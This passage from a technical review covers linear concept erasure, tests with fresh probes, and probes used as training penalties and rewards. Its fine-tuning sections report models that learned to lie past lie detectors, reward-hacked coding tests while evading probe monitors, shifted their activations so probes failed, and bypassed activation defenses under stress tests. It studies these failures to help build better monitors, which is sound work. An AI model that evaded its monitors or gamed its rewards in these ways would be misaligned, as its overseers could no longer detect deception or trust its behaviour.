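where c lists the covariances between the coordinates and the concept, and v = Σ⁻¹c, with Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The vector v is the direction a least-squares probe would use to read the concept, and c is parallel to the difference of means. The simple formula uses one direction for both reading and subtracting.

A small example shows the advantage of using two directions. Let the activation be (s + z, s), where z is the concept, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and s is unrelated information with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the first coordinate covaries with z, so c points along it, while v is proportional to (1, −1) because subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives exactly z. LEACE produces (s, s). Orthogonally projecting out the difference of means produces (0, s). This also removes z, but it erases s from the first coordinate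 and makes the average squared change twice as large.

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from short biographies encoded by BERT, an early language model. Afterward, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. In another test on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully hiding parts of speech from linear classifiers, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

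The guarantee covers one set of activations at one layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) erased a measure of an object's spatial extent from a model's residual stream. After the next attention step, a linear probe again explained 90.9 percent of the variance in that measure, compared with 91.2 percent in the unedited model. The eraser applied to activations averaged over each input's tokens, so the individual tokens may have kept the information. To prevent later layers from rebuilding a concept, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer in order, fitting each eraser on activations changed by the earlier ones. Fitting them all on the unedited model could fail because each edit changes the next layer's input.

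### A concept that no linear probe can read

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, a and b, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other. The concept is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| a | b | Concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the concept is 1, the mean of each coordinate is 0.5. When it is 0, the mean of each is also 0.5. Both covariances are therefore zero, and LEACE leaves the activations exactly as they were. Logistic regression gives every input a probability of 0.5, and any linear score at all has an AUROC of 0.5. (Someone could pick a threshold on a + b that classifies three of the four inputs correctly, but minimizing a convex loss would not lead to it.)

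A nonlinear probe can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals the concept on every row, so its AUROC is 1. The edited model could also recover the concept, by using two units in a feed-forward layer to compute |a − b|. The layer can write the result to the residual stream along a single direction, and a linear probe at the next layer would read it perfectly.

Linear probes can miss a concept in trained networks in a related way. Fel, Kowal and colleagues found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) that LEACE and simple projection in an image model can leave a concept in the covariances between coordinates. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of coordinates, recovers it. Methods for erasing nonlinear information exist, but according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), the earlier ones offer limited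 guarantees, and training against nonlinear adversaries often leaves the erasure incomplete. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Why probes pick up more than the concept

Erasure can fail by leaving information about the concept behind or by removing the wrong information. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied a case that should be easy for a probe, where some coordinates depend only on the concept and predict it perfectly, and others depend only on the main task. They proved that the probe can still use the task coordinates, even though doing so doesn't improve its accuracy.

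The reason is the margin, the distance between the probe's decision boundary and the closest examples. Some probes maximize it directly, and logistic regression approaches the same solution if it trains long enough on separable data. Suppose the activations are (p, m), where the sign of p is the concept and m belongs to the main task. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only p and a probe that uses p + m both classify all four correctly. The first has a margin of 1, while the second has a margin of √2 (about 1.41) because m has the same sign as p on the examples closest to the first probe's boundary. Maximizing the margin therefore selects p + m.

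Erasing that direction turns (p, m) into ((p − m)/2, (m − p)/2). Before the edit, a task classifier that used only the second coordinate would ignore the concept and treat (1, 1) and (−3, 1) identically. After the edit, their second coordinates are 0 and 2, so the erasure has made the classifier depend on the concept. A second round of INLP would find the remaining direction and reduce every activation to (0, 0), erasing the task as well.

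Kumar and colleagues saw both effects in trained models. They applied INLP to classifiers that did not rely on the concept, which a good removal method should have left unchanged. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words tend to accompany contradictions, INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the task and the concept were correlated. Stopping INLP early can also do harm. On a synthetic task with a correlation level of 0.8, task accuracy first dropped after several rounds, by which point changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. Adversarial removal also made a classifier start using a concept it had not relied on.

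They also object to Elazar and Goldberg's use of a successful fresh probe as proof that adversarial removal failed. If 80 percent of the texts with one task label have the concept and 80 percent of those with the other label lack it, a probe can predict the concept with 80 percent accuracy from the task information alone. As a sanity check for any eraser, they suggest running it on a model known not to use the concept and seeing whether the model's behavior changes.

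LEACE does not train a probe, so it avoids the margin problem. But when the task and the concept are correlated, the covariances it erases also include task information.

### What survives within each group

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this correlation in frozen image models. Its medical dataset, CANDID-PTX, contains 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The main task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in about 88 percent of the images with a tube and 11 percent of those without.

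Linear guardedness then creates a new difference between images with and without a tube that share a diagnosis. Suppose a score is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, so a linear probe could use it to predict tubes. To make the means equal while keeping the same gap between diagnoses, the eraser has to lower the score by 0.77 for images with a tube, relative to images with the same diagnosis but no tube. A probe can then use that shift to detect the tube within each diagnosis. He and colleagues proved more generally that if the task and the concept are associated and a linear task signal survives, activations cannot linearly guard the concept both overall and within every task group.

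After LEACE, an attack could still predict tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771 (95 percent interval 0.744 to 0.797). Testing all patients together could hide this, because an attack that was not given the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. Erasure also lowered the AUROC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. There is less evidence within diagnosis groups than the total number of images would imply, since each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no collapsed lung.

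The same team tested 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of faces. In one pair, smiling was the task and high cheekbones were the concept. Across four image models, the average AUROC within task groups was still 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE. Depending on the model, 91.5 to 97.3 percent of the original advantage over guessing remained. Most of what survived here was nonlinear. For CLIP, one of the four models, a linear attack that knew the task label had an average AUROC of only 0.579.

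Their remedy, a version of LEACE that equalizes the concept's class means within each task group, restored the linear lung probe to 0.865. Leakage within groups stayed about the same, at 0.767, because nonlinear probes could still detect the tubes. Language models may have the same problem with groups. After an edit meant to remove deception, a probe for deception could perform at chance on a mixed set of prompts and still work well on the sales prompts alone. Ravfogel and colleagues warned about this in 2020, noting that gender could be hidden across all professions but readable among nurses.

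Finite data weakens the guarantee further. LEACE estimates the class means from a sample, and on that sample a fully fitted logistic regression probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction. On new data the means differ slightly. In He and colleagues' approximation, the squared distance between them after erasure, in whitened coordinates, is about

(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

where d is the number of dimensions, n the size of the fitting sample and p the fraction of it with the concept. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, half of them positive, the best linear probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.65 on new data if both classes were Gaussian. With 100,000 examples it could reach 0.55. A trained probe would do worse, since it has to estimate the remaining direction from its own data. On CelebA, linear probes averaged exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on new faces, while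 nonlinear ones reached 0.863 to 0.903.

### How to run a fresh-probe test

Before fitting the edit, the developer should split the data into four separate parts: one to fit the edit, one to train the fresh probes, a small one to select the probes' settings, and one used only for testing. All versions of the same item should go in the same part. If the same fact appears in an honest prompt in the training data and a deceptive prompt in the test data, a probe may do better on the test because it was trained on that fact. For this reason, He and colleagues split their data by patient or by person. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors in a model's reasoning, also tests a stricter separation. It trains on four types of error and tests on a fifth, and the AUROC stays above 0.91 each time. For deception, a developer could hold out a whole kind of lie.

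The developer then trains at least one linear probe, one quadratic probe and one small neural network on the edited activations. The developer should test both the edited layer and the layers after it, and report results separately for each group that matters for the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fits a separate linear probe within each task class and finds that low overall leakage does not generally mean low leakage within classes.

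Flexible probes can succeed by memorizing, and control labels help detect this. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing words. A linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate on the real labels, at 97.2 and 97.3 percent, but on the random labels the linear probe reached 71.2 percent and the network 92.8 percent. Selectivity, the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so the network's high score is much weaker evidence about the activations.

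In a test of an edited model, the control labels should depend on features that appear in both the training and test data, such as prompt templates or positions in a text. Random labels for individual facts would be useless if no fact appears in both. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so a control probe can still use position but not the differences between activations at that position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

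Control labels can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 percent on randomly assigned part-of-speech labels, even though it appeared highly selective in other tests. Activations contain information about which word is present, so a probe's success on random labels partly reflects that information. Reporting the control score separately is safer than relying only on the difference between the real-label and control scores.

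The developer repeats all of this on the unedited model, with the same data, probe settings and sample sizes. If a probe can't find the concept before the edit, its failure afterward isn't evidence that the edit removed it. The baseline also shows how much the edit changed. A fall in AUROC from 0.90 to 0.70 leaves half of the original advantage over guessing, since (0.70 − 0.5)/(0.90 − 0.5) = 0.5. Sample sizes need to match because probes improve with more data. In simulations in *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of probes for detecting whether a model trained on test questions, using a baseline with half as many items produced false positives 21.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent when the sizes matched. The developer can also erase a random subspace of the same size to see how much of the change any edit of that size would cause.

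Finally, each AUROC needs a confidence interval that reflects variation in the probe's training as well as in the test items. *Excess Separability* finds that resampling test items with a fixed probe understates the uncertainty. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe many times gives a better estimate of the AUROCs that chance can produce. He and colleagues shuffled the concept labels within task groups and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUROCs as a threshold. It was 0.578 for the X-rays, so an AUROC of 0.55 could easily have been noise. Leakage below the threshold could still be harmful, so the developer should decide separately, before running the test, how much leakage would be acceptable.

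### What a positive or negative result means

A result is positive if a fresh probe clearly exceeds both the chance threshold and the controls on new data. The activations then still contain the concept or something correlated with it. Unless the correlation explains the result, the edit did not remove the concept from that layer. The developer can test for this by matching the inputs for length, topic and wording. If only nonlinear probes succeed, a linear eraser may have worked as designed, but the information is still available. Tests of the output can check whether the model still uses it, including causal tests that change a direction and measure the effect.

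A negative result requires the upper end of the AUROC's interval to fall below the level that the developer chose as acceptable. An interval that includes 0.5 is not enough, because an estimate of 0.53 with an interval from 0.45 to 0.61 is compatible with both no leakage and a useful detector. The same kind of probe must also have found the concept in the unedited model. If both conditions hold, the developer may conclude that probes of these kinds, with this much training data, detect the concept no better than the acceptable level in the tested layers on similar inputs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calls its own probes "restricted attacks" because their failure does not rule out a stronger probe. A negative result also does not show what the model will do, and fresh probes on unlearned models sometimes disagree with one another. The result is even weaker evidence if the developer optimized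 the edit against similar probes.

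## Using a probe as a penalty or reward during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a probe's score changes the model's weights, whereas concept erasure can leave them unchanged. Researchers have observed three outcomes of this fine-tuning: the model behaves better, it writes text that the probe misjudges, or it produces different activations for the same text.

### How the score enters training

In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to predict example texts, and the developer adds the probe's score to the loss:

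L = L_text + λ p(h)

Here L_text is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong tokens, p(h) is the probability of bad behavior that the probe computes from the activations h, and λ sets the strength of the probe penalty. Gradients pass through the probe into the model's weights, but the probe stays fixed.

Preference learning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the probe helps decide which answer counts as the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, minimizes

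L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is an answer's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β limits how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls as y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely. The probe doesn't appear in the formula, so no gradient passes through it.

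In reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts the probe's score from the reward, or subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the score passes a threshold. Several experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. Like other policy-gradient methods, GRPO sends no gradient through the probe.

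The developer also has to choose which model supplies the activations. If they come from the model being trained, an update can lower a text's score without changing the text. The score depends only on the text if the developer runs it through a frozen copy, an unchanged earlier version of the model. This second setup resembles an ordinary reward model, which scores answers during training. A commenter on Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* pointed out that such a reward model is basically a linear probe on its own final layer.

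### Selecting less sycophantic answers

Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes an early experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trained a linear probe on the activations of UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. They then replaced the model's reward R with R − λS, where S is the probe's score, and set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward across answers. A separate model, OpenChat-3.5, wrote up to 32 answers to each question, and they kept the one with the highest R − λS.

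The sycophancy test asked the model for feedback on 300 poems. For each poem, the user gave no opinion in one request, liked the poem in another and disliked it in a third. GPT-4 judged whether the feedback in the second and third cases was more positive than in the first. Sycophancy was measured as how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when the user disliked it. This gap would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion and 100 percentage points for one that followed it completely. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a larger set widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the penalized reward.

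GPT-4 judged only the text, so this evidence did not come from the probe. However, Papadatos and Freedman never updated the weights of the model that wrote the answers, so it could not learn to evade the probe.

### Toxicity and retrained probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, updated the weights of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model without safety training. They asked the model to respond to toxic comments from an online collection and used a text classifier to label the responses as toxic or not. They trained each probe on the average activations at layer 20 for 500 of these responses.

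For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each comment. The response the probe scored as least toxic became the preferred answer, and the one it scored as most toxic became the rejected answer. For supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments, with the probe's score as a penalty. This setup represents the case where a developer wants a model to learn the information in unfiltered text without the tone. Before fine-tuning, the model gave toxic responses 22 to 23 percent of the time.

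| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, fresh probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11% | not used | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |

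DPO with a probe cut toxicity by more than a third, while the supervised penalty cut it only from 38 to 35 percent. Toxicity rates came from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the supervised drop amounts to three responses. In a separate set of supervised runs, toxicity was 40 percent without a penalty and between 32 and 42 percent with ten-probe penalties, with no steady improvement as λ rose from 1 to 1,000.

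Newly trained probes still detected toxicity well after every kind of probe-based fine-tuning. With the supervised penalty, the original probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942, and a new probe made up the difference. Wehner and Fritz think fine-tuning lowered all of the original probe's scores but mostly kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. They conclude that developers who can retrain a probe don't need to keep a large set of spares.

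The lowest AUROC in the table, 0.770, followed training that didn't use a probe. A newly trained probe can therefore perform worse even when the model was under no pressure to evade probes, and a developer who saw such a drop after training with a probe could easily mistake it for evasion. A high AUROC doesn't mean that many responses are still toxic, since AUROC doesn't depend on how many are. Wehner and Fritz could not tell whether DPO had removed toxic reasoning or just kept it out of the output.

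The toxicity rates came from a classifier that reads text, but the same classifier had labeled the probes' training data. If it wrongly labels blunt language as toxic, the probes learn the same error, and a drop in blunt language lowers the final measured toxicity rate.

### When lie detectors produced honest models

The toxicity experiment gave the model no reward for being toxic in ways the probe would miss. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) included a similar incentive for deception. Its dataset has about 65,000 examples, each with facts, a question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened.

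The researchers trained a logistic regression probe on 5 percent of the examples, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and used it to help label the rest. Simulated labelers assigned a reward of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a lie the probe caught, and 2 to a lie it missed, and they chose a missed lie over the truth about 73 percent of the time. The researchers then trained models on these preferences and had GPT-4o judge whether the models' new answers contradicted the facts. GPT-4o agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time.

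How often the trained model lied depended heavily on the detector's true-positive rate, the share of lies it catches. With GRPO, 8 percent of the model's answers were lies when the detector caught 95 percent of lies, compared with 93 percent of answers when it caught only 57 percent. Deception rose abruptly, passing 85 percent once the true-positive rate fell below about 75 percent.

A short calculation shows that the model did more than gamble on not getting caught. If the detector catches a lie with probability t, the lie earns on average

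2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer gets a reward of 1, so honesty gets a higher reward on average than lying whenever t is above one-third. At t = 0.57, an ordinary lie would average only 0.29. A model that lies 93 percent of the time under those rewards must have found lies that the detector tends to miss, and nearly all of its answers did score below the detector's threshold.

DPO was much safer than GRPO. Its deception rate was under 25 percent at realistic detection rates, and 15 percent with a detector that caught 82 percent of lies. DPO trains on a fixed pair of answers to each question, so it never scores the model's own lies. GRPO samples several answers from the model itself and reinforces those that evade the detector.

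The third factor was the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model, which was fairly honest in this case. When the detector caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong KL penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90 percent of answers. With the weakest KL penalty, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". The KL penalty mattered far less when the detector caught about 90 percent of lies.

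Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on a frozen copy of the original model throughout, so the trained models could evade it by changing their wording but not by changing their activations. The evasion was incomplete, since many of the undetected lies scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms.

### Reward hacking and the degraded monitor

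Probe penalties at first looked very good on the coding benchmark in *Steering RL Training*. The probe was a logistic regression trained on solutions to held-out problems, including hacked solutions, and had an AUROC of 0.99 before RL training began. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct solution. The model did not learn to overwrite the tests in any of the three runs with the probe penalty, although the probe was right only 80 percent of the time during training.

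For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped 10 percent of the labels from a ground-truth monitor, which checks directly whether a solution cheated. One of the three runs with this monitor learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15 percent. The probe had done better despite being less accurate, and the researchers suggested that it might respond to early signs of hacking, but said this needed more work.

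*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the opposite result on a larger version of the benchmark, with the same model, Qwen3-4B, trained ten times under each condition and for twice as many steps. With a plain probe penalty, the model learned to hack in most runs, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. Ground-truth monitors whose accuracy had been reduced to 90 or even 70 percent matched or beat probes and language-model judges that had been at least as accurate before training.

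The rewards help explain this. A solution earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for valid code. With 10 percent of the labels flipped, a hack escaped the penalty of 3 one time in ten, so on average it earned

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The model could solve about 35 percent of the problems at the point when hacking usually began to increase rapidly, so an honest attempt earned 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 3 for the 10 percent of honest attempts that the monitor wrongly flagged leaves 1.25, which is still more than the hack's average of 0.8. The model can't raise that 0.8 by hacking differently, because the monitor's errors are random. A real probe might also miss 10 percent of hacks, but if it always misses those with a certain kind of comment, the model can add that kind of comment every time and earn 3.5.

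Another difference between the two versions is that the original probe was trained on hacks from the coding environment itself, while the plain probe in the larger study was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three runs that had hacked, it suppressed hacking again, both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, though, the probe scored the trained model's activations 0.32 lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the original model's activations for the same text. The penalty had improved the model's behavior but also made the probe worse at detecting hacks, which a developer who saw only the behavior would have no reason to suspect.

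Comparing the two sets of activations also shows that, under the plain probe penalties, the model first found hacks whose wording already fooled the probe. The second kind of evasion, a shift in the activations, appeared later, after hacking had become common. No gradient passed through the probe, so an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause representation drift.

The penalty may not have caused all of that drift. A commenter who reran part of the benchmark found that the probe's scores on a fixed set of hacks also fell, by 0.17, when the model trained on the loophole with no probe. Fine-tuning the original model on hacks written by a probe-evading model lowered the scores by 0.27, about as much as the penalized training had. The commenter thinks training on hacks makes the model stop treating them as deceptive, which lowers the probe's scores. If that's right, training didn't have to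 select for activations that evade the original probe to make it unreliable.

When a probe did the flagging, discarding flagged solutions instead of penalizing them prevented the drift, but the model still found hacks that the probe missed. Larger penalties and lower thresholds suppressed hacking better but shifted the activations more, and with the heaviest penalty, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40 percent of runs. Language-model judges had a similar weakness. Training against one judge cut that judge's accuracy by 43 percent and the accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in training, by 30 to 34 percent.

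Without a monitor, fewer runs learned to hack when the problems were easier. Every run learned to hack on problems that the model could initially solve 20 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent of runs on problems it could solve 49 percent of the time.

Wong and colleagues applied their lessons to two other environments. In a medical chat that rewarded agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, a plain probe penalty had no effect. Combining a lower threshold, easier questions and discarding flagged responses instead of penalizing them reduced the hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography task that rewarded including more facts, whether or not they were true, the improved probe setup reduced hacking by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68 percent of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30 percent of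 those that emerged during fine-tuning. A more capable judge with a lower threshold reduced hacking in the biography task by 86.2 points.

### Feature rewards step by step

The company Goodfire used probes as a reward for correcting hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, in these steps:

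1. The model answered questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as history, law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, picked out the factual claims in the answers and checked them with web search.
2. The researchers used these labels to train two probes on a frozen copy of the model. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false.
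3. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model in training received it in a separate context. It had to maintain, retract or correct the claim and write a short passage doing so.
4. Another pair of probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, graded the passage. One graded retractions and the other corrections. Both read the frozen copy's activations.
5. The frozen model also judged whether the passage was legible and whether it was substantive and on topic. The reward was the product of these two scores and the probe's score.
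6. Reinforcement learning updated the model for 360 steps, with an extra term that kept corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

Multiplying the scores makes it harder to earn a reward with nonsense. If a garbled passage gets 0.95 from the probe and 0.9 for substance but only 0.1 for legibility, its reward is about 0.09, whereas averaging the three scores would give 0.65. The legibility and substance scores don't protect against a fluent, relevant correction that is false, because only the probe is used to check whether it is true.

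The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

Hallucinations fell by 58 percent, but most of that reduction requires the probes to keep running after training. For every 100 false claims the original model would make, the trained model makes about 90 on its own. Reducing that to 42 requires the probes to flag claims as the model writes, the model to produce 32 possible corrections or retractions for each flagged claim, and the reward probes to help choose the best one. Of this further reduction of 48 false claims, 13 come from correcting individual claims. The other 35 come from inserting the corrections into the answer, after which the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of it.

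Much of that last effect doesn't depend on the training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, reports that inserted corrections reduced hallucinations by 24.9 percent even when the untrained model wrote the corrections. Including the claims it fixed directly, the untrained model with the probes reduced hallucinations by around 31 percent in total. The 58 percent figure is for the model and probes together, so the 10 percent figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know what the training removed from the model.

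Gemini also graded the final results. It reads text and searches the web, so its grades don't depend on the model's activations, but it had supplied the probes' training labels. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of correction, the probes learn to reward that correction and the evaluation counts the hallucination as fixed. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand to look for such errors. They also checked whether the model had simply become vaguer, and found 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before. Scores on standard benchmarks, which test for side effects rather than hallucinations, barely changed.

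Goodfire argues that the frozen copy prevented evasion and that changing behavior was easier than changing representations. In support, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep using a probe after training. It is weaker evidence that a model's representations would stay the same if training rewarded changing them, because the reward here depended only on the text, and changing activations without changing the text could not increase it. The comparison also covers only one training run.

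### What separated the successes from the failures

| Study | Activations the probe read | Was good behavior easy to find and well rewarded? | Measure outside the probe | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Separate reward model | Yes, if one of up to 32 answers was less sycophantic | GPT-4 compares the feedback | Less sycophancy, no weights updated |
| Wehner and Fritz, DPO | Model before training | Yes, the least toxic of five answers | Text classifier, which also labeled the probes' data | 23% toxic before, 14–15% after |
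| Wehner and Fritz, supervised | Model in training | No, the text to be learned was toxic | Same classifier | 35% toxic, 38% without the penalty |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Original model | Easy to find, but earned half as much as an undetected lie | GPT-4o compares answers with the facts | 8% to 93% lies, depending on the detector |
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Model in training | No, the model solved about 20% of problems at first | Full set of unit tests | Most runs with a plain probe penalty hacked |
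| Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | Yes, a retraction is easy to write | Gemini with web search, which also labeled the probes' data | 10% fewer hallucinations, 58% with probes running |

The pattern fits Nanda's argument that a penalty only has to be harder to evade than good behavior is to adopt. Penalties worked least well where the model had to give up much of its reward, or much of its fit to the training text, to behave well. In the lie-detector experiment, the model was given the truth in every example, but GRPO still produced liars when the detector missed enough lies. A good alternative therefore isn't enough if it brings less reward. These studies differ in too many other ways for the table to prove Nanda's argument. The best direct evidence is the effect of easier coding problems, since the researchers changed the difficulty and kept the loophole.

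Using a frozen copy did not always work. Goodfire's models improved with one, but most of Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models with weaker detectors learned to deceive even with one.

All of these studies used a measure besides the probe's score, but some of these measures are more independent of the probe than others. Unit tests neither read activations nor share labels with a probe. The toxicity classifier and Gemini share labels with the probes they help evaluate, so the same labeling errors can affect both the training and the check. None of these experiments tried every available way to defeat the detector. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports deliberate stress tests that made some activation detectors miss harmful behavior, while others held up better.

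A probe may add little where a good independent measure exists. An experiment from July 2026 trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic with a faulty checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer. The prompt showed that wrong answer as a previous attempt, and within about five training steps the model was copying it every time. A linear probe separated copied from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, but comparing the output with the number in the prompt caught every case. Using only the size of the answer gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, when an early warning would have been useful, the probe's AUROC was 0.565.

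The experimenter then made the checker require written steps, to try to produce a hack that would be harder to spot. The model could have invented steps that led to the wrong answer, but it almost never did. It learned to do the arithmetic instead, and its accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent. These were single runs on a toy problem. They don't show how well a probe would work against a hack that no simple check of the output can catch, because the training never produced one.

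## Checking edits made with steering vectors or latent adversarial training

With steering, the same vector is often both the probe and the edit, whereas the two are separate when a developer fine-tunes on a probe's score. Applying the vector can therefore change the probe's score by arithmetic alone, which can look like evidence that the edit worked. Latent adversarial training has a related problem, because developers can test the trained model with the same kind of perturbation that they trained it to resist.

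### One vector for reading and steering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) presented reading and changing a model's activations as two parts of one method. To find a direction for honesty, they ran a chat model on the same texts twice, once with a prompt that called for honesty and once with a reference prompt that did not. They compared the activations at each token of the response and took the direction along which the paired differences varied most. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough. Later work often uses a simpler choice for the direction v, the difference of means.

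They read the trait from an activation h by computing v·h, and changed it by adding or subtracting v or by removing the component of h along v. They warned that a vector that works well for reading a concept may fail to control it, and they trusted reading methods more when the vector also worked for control.

A small example shows what a reading can reveal after each kind of edit. Suppose the average activation is (4, 6) on deceptive texts and (1, 2) on honest ones, so the difference is v = (3, 4). The average reading is then 3×4 + 4×6 = 36 on deceptive texts and 3×1 + 4×2 = 11 on honest ones. The gap is 25, which equals v·v, as it always does when v is the difference of the means.

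Subtracting v once from every activation lowers every reading by 25. Deceptive texts then have an average reading of 11, the same as honest texts had before the edit. The subtraction guarantees this match whatever the model goes on to write, though a developer might report it as the detector now classifying deceptive texts as honest.

Removing the component along v fixes the reading even more tightly. Take a deceptive text with the activation (5, 5) and a reading of 35. The erasure formula subtracts 35/25 = 1.4 times v:

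h′ = (5, 5) − 1.4 × (3, 4) = (0.8, −0.6)

The new reading is 3×0.8 − 4×0.6 = 0. Every other text would also get a reading of 0.

The edit sets the reading along v to 0, but whether the model still lies depends on how later layers use the two numbers. If it lies when the first number is above 1, the edit stops the lie by lowering that number from 5 to 0.8. If it lies when four times the first number minus three times the second is above 1, the edit doesn't stop the lie, because that quantity is 5 before and after.

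Removal can also change the model's behavior simply because it makes the activations unlike any the model normally computes. Honest texts had an average reading of 11, so a reading of 0 is unusual for both groups. The developer could instead set every reading to 11, which would change the activations on honest texts less, but the reading would still not be evidence about behavior because the developer chose it.

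A probe reading at a later layer is more informative because the arithmetic of the edit doesn't determine it. But if the later probe is built from the same examples as the vector v, it can still reflect quirks of those examples.

### Persona vectors and training with a steering vector

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the difference of means to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, which an automated procedure turns into the two contrasting groups of examples. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, which is useful if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident. Developers can also monitor the trait by measuring the model's activations along the vector. Researchers later built ten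 such vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions used in psychology, and found that they could combine traits by adding vectors together.

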